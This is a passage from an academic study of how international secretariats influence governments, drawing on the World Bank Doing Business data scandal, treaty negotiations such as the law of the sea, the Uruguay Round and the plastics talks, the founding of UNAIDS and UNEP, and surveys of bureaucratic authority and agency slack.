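The fullest account of those events comes from the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired in January 2021. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The lawyers did not check the data themselves, because the Bank's own review had already done so.

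In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital. President Jim Yong Kim and his deputy Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive officer, led the campaign, and they needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. Its score had risen, but several countries ranked close to it had improved more.

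On 16 October the team approved the report for printing. The next day Kim's aides met its leaders and told them to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th. According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva then took over and rejected the idea for political reasons. The team then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results rather than their average, but the same rule would have helped other countries with data from two cities.

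Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders and by then Georgieva's adviser, worked with the team's leaders on another solution. They looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. They chose three, which concerned a law on secured loans and the time needed to comply with regulations. They picked the loan law because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law. The changes raised China to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

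A senior manager told the investigators that Georgieva had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, but thought his aides had probably tried to do what they believed he wanted. The investigators also stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of misconduct.

### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

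By 2019 Djankov ran the department's research on indicators. In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan ranked first among the most improved countries and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues report that Djankov told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. When an employee travelled to Jordan and found its data correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. A related change raised the score but not the rank of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system.

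Djankov said two officials responsible for the Middle East had prompted this, but they denied it. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters Doing Business measured. The Bank was therefore selling help with improving a score it also awarded, and a better rank made the advice look effective.

Azerbaijan's data changed in the other direction. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local experts who answered the questionnaires. The team's check confirmed most of the reforms, but he had the team leave out three. He also brought forward a new method for scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that both decisions made the report more accurate, though he admitted he might have been wrong to introduce the method without notice. A government that wants a better rank has reason to coach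 respondents, so his suspicion was not absurd, but he overruled the people who had examined the evidence.

In December 2020 the World Bank (2020) published its review of the data, with corrected results for the four countries. Rao (2020) reports the ranks:

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
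| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

China's score fell from 65.3, the figure in Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021), to 64.5, according to ANI. That difference of 0.8 points lowered its rank by seven places. Azernews' *World Bank* reports that Azerbaijan's score rose from 76.7 to 78.5, a difference of 1.8 points that raised its rank by six places. Scores were therefore more than twice as closely spaced around China's as around Azerbaijan's. For Saudi Arabia, the rank mattered less than the list of improvers, which the Bank found it would not have led with correct data, according to ThePrint.

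### Georgieva's denial

Georgieva had become head of the IMF in 2019. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reproduces a statement in which she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She told IMF staff that she had only asked for China's data to be "double-checked" and "triple-checked". She also denied asking Djankov to get involved, and he denied revising the report. Machen and colleagues believed the managers who contradicted Georgieva and Djankov, partly because emails and the Bank's door records supported the managers' accounts.

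The IMF's Executive Board questioned both Georgieva and the lawyers. On 11 October 2021 it announced that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her. This left the investigators' account disputed but not refuted. The Bank's review separately confirmed the data changes, so those are not in doubt.

### Who noticed

Outsiders had little chance of spotting the altered figures. Questionnaire answers were confidential, the Bank did not publish the reasoning behind each score, and the draft ranks were internal. Lawyers who knew China's loan law could have disputed the score, but the team had chosen that law because a higher score was defensible. Member countries with inflated scores also had no reason to complain, unlike Azerbaijan, which could see that the report left out some of its reforms.

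The staff who revealed the data changes had made them themselves. In April 2020, after Djankov had left, employees raised anonymous concerns in a staff survey. The acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure, and eight members did so in June. The internal auditors later interviewed 15 of the team's staff. Nine said that managers had directly or indirectly pressed them to manipulate data, and eight of them, the same eight who had reported pressure in June, said they had done it. Many had feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts could have lost their right to stay in the United States.

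Auditors could have found the problem much earlier. Over three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank, and the nine irregular changes were the only ones without a properly documented reason. Routine checks did not stop them, and five had passed all three reviewers. Management did not inform the member governments' representatives on the Bank's Board, including the directors for the affected countries, until August 2020, shortly before it told the public.

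### Business Ready

The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on the day it released the lawyers' report. Michael Klein, a former vice president who helped launch the project, had argued the year before that it was fundamentally sound and should continue, though he was willing to reopen the debate about overall rankings (Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*).

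Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies, and the 2025 edition covered 101. Business Ready combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, so it measures practice as well as formal rules. It also covers public services. The Bank publishes scores for each topic but no overall ranking. It has promised to release the detailed data and the tools to recalculate the scores, much as Machen and colleagues had recommended.

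These rules would make it easier to catch errors in calculation, but they would not necessarily have exposed what happened in 2017, because applying the formula to China's altered data would have produced the published score. To notice the alteration, an outsider would have had to compare the final version with the original answers or the draft. Anonymous answers could reveal a false number of days, but they could not settle how many marks a disputed law deserves. Dropping the overall ranking may do more to protect the staff, because a small change in one score no longer moves a country seven places in a ranking that the press reports. It may also weaken the pressure to reform, which came largely from that press coverage.

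### Staff power or state power?

The ranking is good evidence that a secretariat can influence governments on a subject they never gave it authority over. According to Doshi and colleagues, it survived political resistance from powerful states, including China and Russia. A Chinese-led campaign to remove the ranks failed, so the staff were not simply doing what large members wanted. The ranking also led ministries to rewrite their laws without any vote by the Bank's Board.

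But governments cared so much about the ranking that they had reason to lobby over it and managers had reason to interfere. China could not abolish the ranking, but it could make the Bank's leaders worry about losing its support. This resembles the model by Malis and colleagues, in which staff favour a powerful state without being told to, although China was not the Bank's dominant shareholder. The Saudi change fits the model less well, because the investigators found several possible motives, including Djankov's public prediction that the country's results would improve. In Azerbaijan's case, they traced the changes to one manager's distrust of its government and found no other state behind them.

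Managers had power over the Doing Business team because they controlled the report's release and the analysts' careers, not because of information they held. The analysts had the data and the skill to interpret them, and they told their superiors that China's draft figures were accurate. Overrides of the IMF's debt ratings raise a similar suspicion, but in those cases staff must explain why they depart from the mechanical result, whereas the Doing Business team changed the inputs and left the formula untouched.

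This harmed Jordan, which had done nothing wrong. A Bank employee had visited the country and confirmed its reforms, but the published report listed Saudi Arabia first, and Jordan's government could not have learned why from reading it.

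## Who drafts the text: secretariats in treaty negotiations

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and their delegates can argue over every word, whereas the World Bank's staff could rank countries without asking them. But somebody has to write the draft, and in most talks this work falls to a chair and a secretariat. The chair is usually a diplomat whom the states elect. The secretariat keeps the records, compiles proposals and often drafts for the chair. A "chair's text" may therefore contain a good deal of staff work, and outsiders seldom learn how much.

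### The only offer on the table

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what a drafter gains when voters can only accept or reject a proposal. In one of their examples, an official proposes an American school budget, and if local voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want and faces no competing proposal.

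The same reasoning applies to a treaty. Suppose a new rule can range in strictness from 0 to 10, where 0 is equivalent to no deal. The pivotal member, whose vote decides whether a proposal passes, wants 4, and the drafter wants 10. Each judges a result only by its distance from what it wants. No deal and a rule at 8 are both four points from the pivotal member's preference, so it will accept anything up to 8. The drafter proposes 8, and the proposal passes, leaving the member no better off than it would have been without a treaty.

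Now suppose the existing rule is at 3, one point below the pivotal member's preferred point of 4. The pivotal member then rejects anything above 5. In general, the drafter's limit is twice the pivotal member's preferred point, minus the existing rule. If the existing rule is at 4 or higher, the drafter cannot raise it.

A bad fallback therefore helps the drafter. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them. In the treaty example, a secretariat that needed consent for everything could get a rule of 8, while one that could impose a rule of 3 by itself would get no more than 5 by asking for a stricter one. This power does not depend on an information asymmetry, because nobody in the model is misinformed.

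### Why real drafters get less

Delegates can amend a treaty text. If the pivotal member can change a proposed 8 to 4 and the others accept the change, the drafter gains nothing from having written the text. Although the model assumes a single vote, governments can also reject a draft, ask for another and meet again the next year.

Many talks also require consensus. Suppose the example has two more members, one that wants 1 and one that wants 9, and no deal again counts as 0. Under majority rule, the members that want 4 and 9 can together pass a rule of 8. If all three have to agree, nothing above 2 will pass, because the member that wants 1 will refuse it.

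Drafters still have some power, because amending a text takes time and goodwill. Delegates put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. A clause without brackets looks settled, and a government that dislikes it has to reopen it, which is harder if its only delegate is in another meeting. Drafters can also tie unpopular clauses to popular ones, as IMF management did when it put a policy change inside the report on the Greek loan.

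In the model, the drafter knows what everyone will accept. A real chair has to find out, usually by meeting delegations one at a time. Delegations tell the chair things that they hide from one another, and staff who sit in on the meetings learn them too. This information advantage differs from those in the IMF and IAEA cases because it concerns what the members themselves will accept, rather than a country's debts or uranium.

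### The law of the sea, 1975

In 1974 about 140 states met in Caracas to negotiate a treaty on the law of the sea, covering matters from fishing to deep seabed mining. They left with many rival proposals and no common text. At the next session, in Geneva in 1975, the conference asked the chairs of its three main committees to write a single negotiating text, with each chair drafting the part on his committee's subjects. The chairs came from Cameroon, El Salvador and Bulgaria. They handed out their drafts just before the session ended, so delegates had no time to reject them before going home.

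The drafts were informal and committed nobody, but delegations now had to win support for changing the chair's text rather than for their own proposals. The 1975 text already contained a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and an economic zone of up to 200, and both are in the final treaty. This is weak evidence that the chairs imposed these limits, since many states had favoured both in Caracas.

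Seabed mining is a better test, because states were deeply divided over it. In 1977 the committee's chair, Paul Engo of Cameroon, altered a compromise that delegates had spent weeks negotiating under Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister. The changes favoured the developing countries, and the head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, called the result unacceptable. In 1978 the conference took back much of the power over the text that it had given chairs in 1975. Under a new rule, no chair could revise the text on his own initiative. A revision had to come out of the negotiations or have widespread and substantial support in the full conference.

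The UN secretariat serviced the talks, helped the chairs and wrote studies, but the chairs issued the texts under their own names and took the blame for them. The staff also had no monopoly on expertise. When delegates negotiated how much mining companies should pay, they drew heavily on a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The conference adopted the treaty in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of the mining rules, and did not join. It thought it could manage without the treaty, so a drafter could put little pressure on it by warning that there might be no deal. In 1994 governments substantially changed the mining rules in a further agreement.

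### Dunkel's draft, 1991

Arthur Dunkel, a Swiss official, headed the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as its Director-General. He also chaired the committee of officials that oversaw the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The talks began in 1986 and were due to finish in December 1990, but broke down over farm subsidies.

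On 20 December 1991 Dunkel issued a draft of the entire agreement, more than 400 pages long. Much of it recorded what negotiators had already agreed. Where they had not agreed, Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups wrote their own compromises, with help from the staff. He presented the draft as a package, so a government could not easily accept the chapters it liked and reject the rest.

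The European Community objected to the farm chapter, in which Dunkel had proposed that countries cut the volume of their subsidized exports by 24 per cent. In November 1992 American and European negotiators agreed at Blair House in Washington on 21 per cent, along with other changes. The United States also won late changes to the rules on anti-dumping duties. Most of the remaining draft went into the agreements that governments signed in Marrakesh in 1994.

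The United States and Europe were thus among the few who could reopen the chapters that mattered most to them. But a clause that survived was not necessarily the secretariat's idea. The chapter on patents and copyright changed little after 1991 and mostly gave the United States, Europe and Japan what they had asked for.

The two largest traders also controlled what would happen to a country that refused the package. After they joined the WTO, they withdrew from the old GATT, so that country would have lost its treaty rights in their markets. In the numerical example, this is like moving the existing rule from 3 back to 0, which raises the highest value the pivotal member will accept from 5 to 8. Dunkel and his staff had written the offer, but they could not have withdrawn those rights from countries that refused it.

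Dunkel's own influence was probably greatest on timing. The talks had been stuck for a year, and a full draft from the United States or the European Community would have looked like a bid for advantage. Dunkel had the authority to issue one because he chaired the talks, but the capacity to assemble 400 pages of consistent legal text came largely from his staff. Because he was both chair and head of the secretariat, historians cannot cleanly divide the credit between the two roles.

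Elsig (2011), in *Principal-Agent Theory and the World Trade Organization*, studied how the WTO secretariat's staff assist negotiations and found evidence that their influence was declining. He calls this a puzzle of "missing delegation". Trade rules have become more technical, which should make governments rely more on experts. Elsig treats the WTO as a "complex agency" with several kinds of actors, including the staff and member governments' representatives, and cautions readers about where in an organization its problems arise. Ambassadors in Geneva are also agents, answerable to their governments, and may have their own reasons for keeping the drafting away from the staff.

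### The plastics talks, 2025 and after

In August 2025 the chair of the UN talks on plastic pollution issued two drafts within 34 hours, and the member states accepted neither. Governments had been negotiating since 2022 and disagreed mainly on whether the treaty should limit plastic production or deal only with waste.

Governments negotiating the plastics treaty had also never settled how to make decisions. At a session in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, objected to a standard rule that allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. According to Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*, delegates spent two of their five days on the dispute and in effect put the rule in brackets. Any determined state could then block the treaty. David Azoulay, a lawyer quoted there, argues that the mere possibility of a vote makes governments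 negotiate in good faith, because none of them wants to lose one.

The secretariat's work is fairly easy to trace. At the members' request, it wrote a paper of options for the Paris session. In Geneva in 2025, delegates from 183 states worked in four groups on a chair's text from the previous December. Parts of that text had so many brackets that many found them hard to decipher. After the first week, the secretariat combined the groups' results into an "Assembled Text", which gathered the options without choosing between them. *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks, says that the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, presented the text as a snapshot for information only.

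Vayas made the choices himself. On 13 August the groups closed without knowing whether his next text would use their work. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that day that many delegations asked to continue in a "country driven process". His draft came out at 2.50 that afternoon. Down To Earth's *INC 5.2* (2025) reports that more than 80 countries refused to negotiate on it, while Saudi Arabia called it a "milestone". TRT World's *Plastic pollution treaty talks in turmoil as nations reject draft*, however, reports that oil-producing states also rejected it because it crossed their "red lines". These accounts can both be true if those states liked the draft's direction but wanted the treaty's scope narrower still.

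After consulting a small working group and other members, Vayas circulated a second version at 12.48 a.m. on 15 August (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 15 August 2025*, 2025). The full meeting opened at 6.12 a.m. and ended without a treaty. Some delegations had found his texts "imbalanced", and many complained that they could not follow how the texts had been produced.

Because of the consensus rule, Vayas had to satisfy the states that wanted the least, so he could offer only a weak treaty. In the simple model, the states that wanted a strong treaty would have accepted it, since a rule at 2 is closer to 9 than no rule is. They refused, perhaps because they expected another round or feared that a weak treaty would remove the pressure for a better one. The model leaves out both considerations. The staff may have helped write the chair's drafts, but nothing in the published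 accounts suggests that they steered the talks, and the drafts failed anyway.

It was then unclear which text the next round would start from. In *Resumed fifth global plastics treaty negotiations end with no agreement*, Pacific Environment expected a return to the December 2024 text. Vayas resigned. EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* describes a one-day session on 7 February 2026 that dealt only with electing officers and administrative matters. The new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, avoided issuing a formal draft and in August 2026 put out an informal "Aid to Negotiations", which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published.

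A legal specialist at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, accused the secretariat and the chair of moving the talks behind closed doors (Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*). Cordano replied that the content was "completely within the prerogative of members" (Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty*). The heads of delegation then discussed the document for four days in Bangkok. Greenpeace Thailand complained that observers and the media could not attend (Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty*, 2026).

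The revised version followed around the start of December. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* quotes its scope clause, under which the treaty "does not apply to hydrocarbons and their derivatives" or to the production of plastic polymers. Brackets surround a few words of the clause, such as "levels of" before "production", but not the exclusion itself, so governments that want production limits now have to argue for removing it. Critics quoted in SEJ's *New Plastics Treaty Doc ‘Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis’* (2026) think the text favours the US and Saudi Arabia. It may equally reflect the chair's guess that no treaty with production limits can pass under a consensus rule. Vayas's drafts failed, and it is not yet clear whether Cordano's informal text will succeed. It is likely to be the basis for formal talks in Nairobi in March 2027.

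### Officials who design new organizations

Governments sometimes let the staff of existing organizations go far beyond drafting a text and help design new organizations, even when the staff oppose the idea. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) try to explain why in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, a manuscript that became a journal article in 2014. They argue that designing an organization well takes effort, and that officials who expect to lose money and duties to the new body will make that effort only if they get a say in the design. The more these officials prefer the status quo, the more say governments must offer them, until delegating is no longer worthwhile. Standard theory, by contrast, predicts that governments give an agent less freedom the more they disagree with it.

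The main case is UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS. By the early 1990s the WHO, the World Bank and four other bodies each ran an AIDS programme. In 1993 wealthy donor governments demanded a single organization, and all six secretariats objected. The donors threatened to cut off funds, but the threat was not credible because they needed the staff's knowledge and contacts in affected countries. The donors gave way and let the six secretariats design UNAIDS. The officials at first wanted to select the board themselves. The final version had 22 rotating seats for states, permanent seats for the six sponsoring organizations and five seats for civil society groups, which no UN governing board had included before.

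The staff clearly had influence here, and one Dutch official complained that they had been "too powerful". They did not get this influence by misleading anyone. The donors knew what the staff wanted and accepted their terms.

The statistical evidence is more limited. Johnson and Urpelainen took a random sample of 180 organizations and sorted them by how much expertise their work requires, using keywords such as "satellite" and "forum" in their descriptions. Of the 39 that needed the least expertise, states alone had created 64 per cent, and officials had a significant role in designing 3 per cent. Of the 39 that needed the most, the shares were 23 and 21 per cent. This supports the idea that governments turn to officials when they need expertise. The data cannot test the more surprising claim about disagreement because they do not record what the officials wanted or the burden the work placed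 on them.

Governments can also give a secretariat freedom because they expect to influence it informally. Archival records of the negotiations that created UNEP in 1972 show that powerful countries, led by the United States, wanted its secretariat to have as much autonomy as possible, while developing countries wanted governments to control it closely. The powerful countries expected to influence the staff through informal channels such as funding, and the developing countries expected to have less of that influence. A strong governing council suited them better, and they helped to enlarge it. The drafters had agreed on 48 seats, an Australian amendment raised this to 54, and the UN General Assembly, led by developing countries, raised it to 58.

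Bauer and colleagues found that a secretariat's formal autonomy is a poor guide to how its staff behave. The UNEP records suggest one reason, which is that a strong state may favour formal autonomy because it weakens the other members' control more than the state's own. Powerful governments' choices at the start gave UNEP some of its room to lead, although scholars have often cited it as a secretariat that led governments.

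The United States later used its funding to restrain UNEP. Around 1980 the staff drew up an ambitious environmental programme for the Caribbean, with more than 60 projects. The United States was paying about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed ending this contribution, and it eventually reduced it. The staff stayed in the negotiations, but the United States and other governments now vetted their suggestions thoroughly. The convention that 13 countries signed in 1983 left out the specific targets and standards the staff had wanted. Johnson and Urpelainen contrast this case with UNAIDS, because UNEP's staff wanted more change than the governments did and would have worked on the programme without any inducement.

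## What the cases share, and evidence from other organizations

The United States restrained UNEP's staff with money rather than better information. Knowing more did not guarantee success in other cases either. The IAEA's inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear program but could not stop the war. World Bank analysts knew that China's draft figures were accurate, but their managers had the figures changed. For nine decisions, the table shows who held each of the four advantages, who could check the secretariat, and who got the outcome they wanted.

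| Decision | Data | Skill to interpret them | Official assessment | Timing and wording | Rival sources | Whose preferences prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF loan to Argentina, 2018 | Argentina, IMF staff | Staff, large treasuries | Staff | Staff, management | Large treasuries | Board, management and Argentina, who agreed |
| IMF loan to Greece, 2010 | Greece, IMF staff, European institutions | The same institutions, large treasuries | Staff | Management | European Commission and ECB | Euro-area governments on the loan, management on the rule change |
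| IAEA and Iran, 2002–06 | Iran, inspectors, intelligence services | Inspectors, a few governments | Director General reported, Board decided | Director General for reports, Board for votes | Intelligence services | European governments, until their talks failed |
| IAEA and Iran, 2025–26 | Inspectors, then mostly Iran | Inspectors, a few governments | Director General reported, Board decided | Western governments set the deadline, Director General chose the words | Intelligence services, satellite images | Western governments in the votes, Iran on access |
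| WHO and COVID-19, January 2020 | Mostly China | Expert committee, WHO staff | Director-General | Director-General | Other countries with early cases | The committee's slight majority, which the Director-General followed |
| WHO and mpox, 2022 | Many governments | Experts, WHO staff | Director-General | Director-General | National health agencies | Director-General |
| World Bank and China's rank, 2017 | Bank staff | Bank staff | Bank staff | Managers | Almost none | Managers, in China's favour |
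| GATT draft, 1991 | Governments | Staff, large delegations | None | Dunkel and his staff | Large members' own experts | United States and European Community on the chapters they reopened, Dunkel on timing |
| Design of UNAIDS, from 1993 | Six secretariats | Six secretariats | None | Six secretariats | Few | Donors on having one programme, secretariats on its design |

### Where the staff prevailed

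A secretariat held the decisive data alone in only two of these decisions, on China's rank and on UNAIDS. In the others, governments supplied much of the data or had their own. The Doing Business team came closest to holding all four advantages, but its managers still overruled it.

The clearest successes for secretariats are the systemic exemption at the IMF, the mpox declaration and the design of UNAIDS. IMF management put the new exemption into three sentences of a long report, Tedros made the mpox declaration under a power that the regulations gave him, and the six secretariats bargained openly over work that donors could not do themselves. None of these successes depended on misleading governments about the facts, and data of their own would have helped members little. Euro-area governments knew far more about Greece than most IMF directors did, yet the exemption also surprised the directors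 who represented those governments.

Powerful members usually got most of what they wanted on questions they cared about. The main exception in the table is ElBaradei, who refused to use the word "non-compliance" in 2003 when Washington wanted him to. But three European governments that also wanted to wait supported him, so he was siding with some powerful members against another. The Doing Business rankings, which survived a campaign led by China, are a different kind of exception.

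The table cannot show how often staff prevail, because its cases are famous disputes. Investigators looked into them because a loan failed, a war began or someone complained. Routine technical decisions attract less attention, and staff may have more influence over them.

### What reviews and surveys add

In *International bureaucracies and their influence on policy-making* (2016), Eckhard and Ege reviewed research on such influence. They searched by keyword for works from the previous 50 years and identified a core of 83 books and articles. They found general agreement that international officials influence policy, and that the amount varies with a decision's scope and how much political attention it attracts. Scholars agreed much less on how the influence works or what motivates the staff, and their disagreements mostly followed disciplinary lines.

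The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Eckhard and Ege note that not all of the studies aimed to identify a cause. Researchers may also prefer to study secretariats that they expect to be influential. According to work by Tana Johnson, cited in *The heart of bureaucratic power* (Liese, Herold and colleagues, 2021), officials have more autonomy when an issue attracts little attention. The systemic exemption fits this well.

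Liese and colleagues surveyed the heads of policy units in national ministries, who receive secretariats' advice. The survey covered nine secretariats, including those of the IMF, the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), across four areas of finance and four of agriculture. They received 362 questionnaires from 121 countries, a response rate of 38 per cent. Almost half of the respondents had worked in their area for more than ten years.

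For the main question, which set a high bar, officials rated from 1 to 7 how far their unit had considered a secretariat's advice because it regarded the secretariat as an expert whose advice needed no further examination. The IMF scored highest on average, but officials' answers about the same secretariat varied widely. The IMF, the World Bank and the OECD all had less authority in monetary policy than in other areas.

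The researchers then compared these answers with the same officials' views of each secretariat. Officials deferred most to secretariats that they believed were helping to solve global problems. A rating of this impact that was one standard deviation (the typical spread of answers) higher was associated with about 0.53 standard deviations more expert authority. This fell to 0.36 after controlling for pressure from others, the organization's power to coerce, and whether its advice suited national policy. The link with perceived objectivity, meaning freedom from ideological bias, was much weaker, at 0.12 before those controls and 0.14 after.

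Officials who thought a secretariat favoured some countries over others deferred to it about as much as those who thought it impartial. This contradicts the common assumption that perceived bias reduces deference, but it is consistent with Dessein's argument that governments may rationally rely on experts they know to be biased. It also means members cannot count on visible favouritism to weaken a secretariat's authority.

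The evidence on the knowledge gap itself is more tentative. Liese and colleagues used the size of a country's economy as a proxy for expertise, assuming that a small economy supports fewer experts. They did not ask officials how much they knew, because people tend to overrate their own expertise. Officials from smaller economies deferred more, with a coefficient of 0.18, or 0.16 with the additional controls, but small economies differ from large ones in many other ways.

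When the researchers split the sample, the link with the knowledge gap was statistically significant only where coercion or pressure was low, or where the advice suited national policy. The gap may still matter in the other cases. For example, only 94 observations concerned advice that did not suit national policy, and the estimate for them, 0.11, is too imprecise to rule out the 0.19 found where the advice did suit it.

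The link with impact may also be inflated, because each official rated a secretariat's impact and its authority in the same questionnaire, and a generally favourable opinion could have raised both scores. Liese and colleagues took precautions against this and found no sign of it in a statistical test, but they acknowledge the test's limits. The survey also measured whether ministries consider advice on national policy, which is several steps away from changing a vote in a governing body.

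### Which organizations slip from control

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, looked for features of an organization that are associated with actions its members did not want. They coded 23 reports on 16 United Nations (UN) institutions, all written by the Joint Inspection Unit, an outside body that evaluates UN organizations. They counted the tourism agency as two cases, before and after a reorganization, which brought the total to 17.

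The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that consistently accompany an outcome. Two combinations accompanied agency slack. In both, the secretariat rather than the member states controlled hiring and promotion. In one, outside groups such as companies and campaigners also had wide access to the organization. In the other, the organization's mandate was vague and its head had delegated much authority to lower levels. Together, they covered nine of the eleven cases of slack.

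The exceptions make the role of staffing less clear. Governments largely controlled hiring at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime through money they had reserved for particular purposes, but the researchers still found slack. They found little slack at the Food and Agriculture Organization, even though its secretariat controlled hiring. They attribute this partly to short contracts, since staff who soon leave have less opportunity to pursue their own policies, and partly to the organization's narrow mandate.

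Heldt and colleagues could not observe slack directly, so they inferred it from members' reactions. They checked whether members had hired an outside evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, cut the budget or reduced the staff, and counted a case as slack if at least two of these had happened. They admit that members may not yet have punished some slack and that budgets can fall for other reasons. At the UN's trade and development body, for example, voluntary contributions fell from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010. The researchers counted this as a sign of slack, but those years also included a global financial crisis.

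A reaction may also come from one government rather than from the members as a whole. The United States stopped paying its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, after UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011. Heldt and colleagues call the admission slippage, but other member states had supported it. If the principal is the membership as a whole, the episode may show only that a powerful member lost a vote.

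The study is better evidence about which secretariats provoke their members than about which ones successfully steer them, because a secretariat that misled its members without their noticing would provoke no reaction and count as obedient.

### Staff who already know what members want

Bauer and colleagues compared formal autonomy with working style in nine secretariats, using 124 interviews from 2015 to 2017. They scored how staff handled nine activities, from raising new issues to promoting policies after adoption. The styles ranged from servants, who wait for requests, to entrepreneurs, who push their own ideas.

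The IMF scored high on both autonomy and entrepreneurship. One staff member, comparing it with a previous employer, said that IMF "staff think they could make the decisions themselves". The staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO) also had considerable autonomy but mostly acted as servants. "We are the pen holders, we do as told," one said. The UN refugee agency was formally weak and depended on about twenty governments for money, but its staff said they were willing to clash with donors and did much of their persuading in private.

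These are the staff's descriptions of themselves. ILO officials may call themselves neutral because neutrality is useful to them, and IMF officials may exaggerate their independence.

Two of the nine activities raise a harder problem. Staff scored as more entrepreneurial if they found out early what members wanted and took account of it in their drafts. This makes sense if they use the knowledge to get their own ideas adopted. But they might also use it to drop any idea that members would dislike, in which case the members control them without giving an order.

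Suppose a board approves 95 of 100 staff proposals. The staff might be steering the board, which would have rejected 30 of the 95 if its directors had known more. Or the staff might have wanted 40 other projects but never proposed them because they expected the board to reject them. The approval rate would be the same in either case, or if both were true.

Researchers need to know what the staff would have proposed if they had not expected a reaction. Sometimes a rule provides a benchmark, as when Lang and Presbitero compared the IMF's official debt ratings with the mechanical ones. Earlier drafts can also help. Investigators could see that the World Bank had changed China's score because they had the version the team had approved for printing. Neither method reveals ideas that the staff gave up before writing them down.

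Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2020), in *Improving generalizability in transnational bureaucratic influence research*, treat the lack of a systematic way to observe influence as a central problem for the field. Ege et al. (2021) traced the origins of a WHO plan on noncommunicable diseases and an ILO resolution on work in global supply chains, cases they chose because influence seemed likely. Such studies can show how staff work, but not how often they succeed. Bauer et al. (2022) describe a general trade-off between analytic depth and breadth. Surveys such as the one by Liese and colleagues cover more secretariats but have to rely on perceptions.

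### How members rebuild their own knowledge

Governments that suspect a secretariat of steering them can learn more mainly by placing their citizens on its staff, setting up an office to evaluate it, making it publish its work, or employing their own experts.

Parízek, in *International Organisations' Quest for Information*, notes that several organizations set each country's target share of staff posts mainly by its economic power. His 2017 work examines the national make-up of secretariats as a way for states to control them. But citizens of low-income countries also bring the secretariat knowledge of local conditions that official reports leave out, so appointing them can widen the staff's information advantage over other member states.

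The best-placed countries also gain most from this arrangement. Secretariats have long favoured staff from developed Western countries, and Parízek and Stephen report in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations* that rising powers have had mixed success in changing this. Their earlier study, *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (2021), finds that the staffs of UN bodies became more representative between 1997 and 2015. Powerful states kept an advantage over roughly the same period, but it shrank.

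*Behind closed doors (2024)*, a study based on interviews with UN officials, describes how governments get around formal hiring rules by using their financial contributions and personal networks, and by grooming candidates through educational programmes. According to the study, these tactics affect access to sensitive information as well as staffing. This is direct evidence that appointments can give governments inside knowledge, though interviews cannot show how much governments learn or whether it improves their decisions.

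The method also has a drawback. Heldt and colleagues note that staff on loan from governments are expected to put their governments' interests first. A secretariat made up largely of such staff would keep fewer secrets from its best-represented members, but other members would have less reason to trust its findings.

Evaluation offices have the best record of establishing what a secretariat knew and did. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office used internal documents to reconstruct what directors had known about Greece, and the World Bank's auditors identified the irregular changes to the Doing Business data. But the IMF office's account appeared six years after the loan, and the World Bank review began only after employees had complained.

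There is less evidence that evaluation changes behaviour. Eight years after criticizing the consultation on Greece, the IMF's evaluators found that the problem persisted, and it is too early to judge the changes management has promised since. Coverage is also incomplete elsewhere. The Joint Inspection Unit oversees 28 UN entities, but Heldt and colleagues found at least one of its standardized management reports for only 16. Their study cannot show whether evaluators reduce slack, because it counts hiring an evaluator as a sign of slack.

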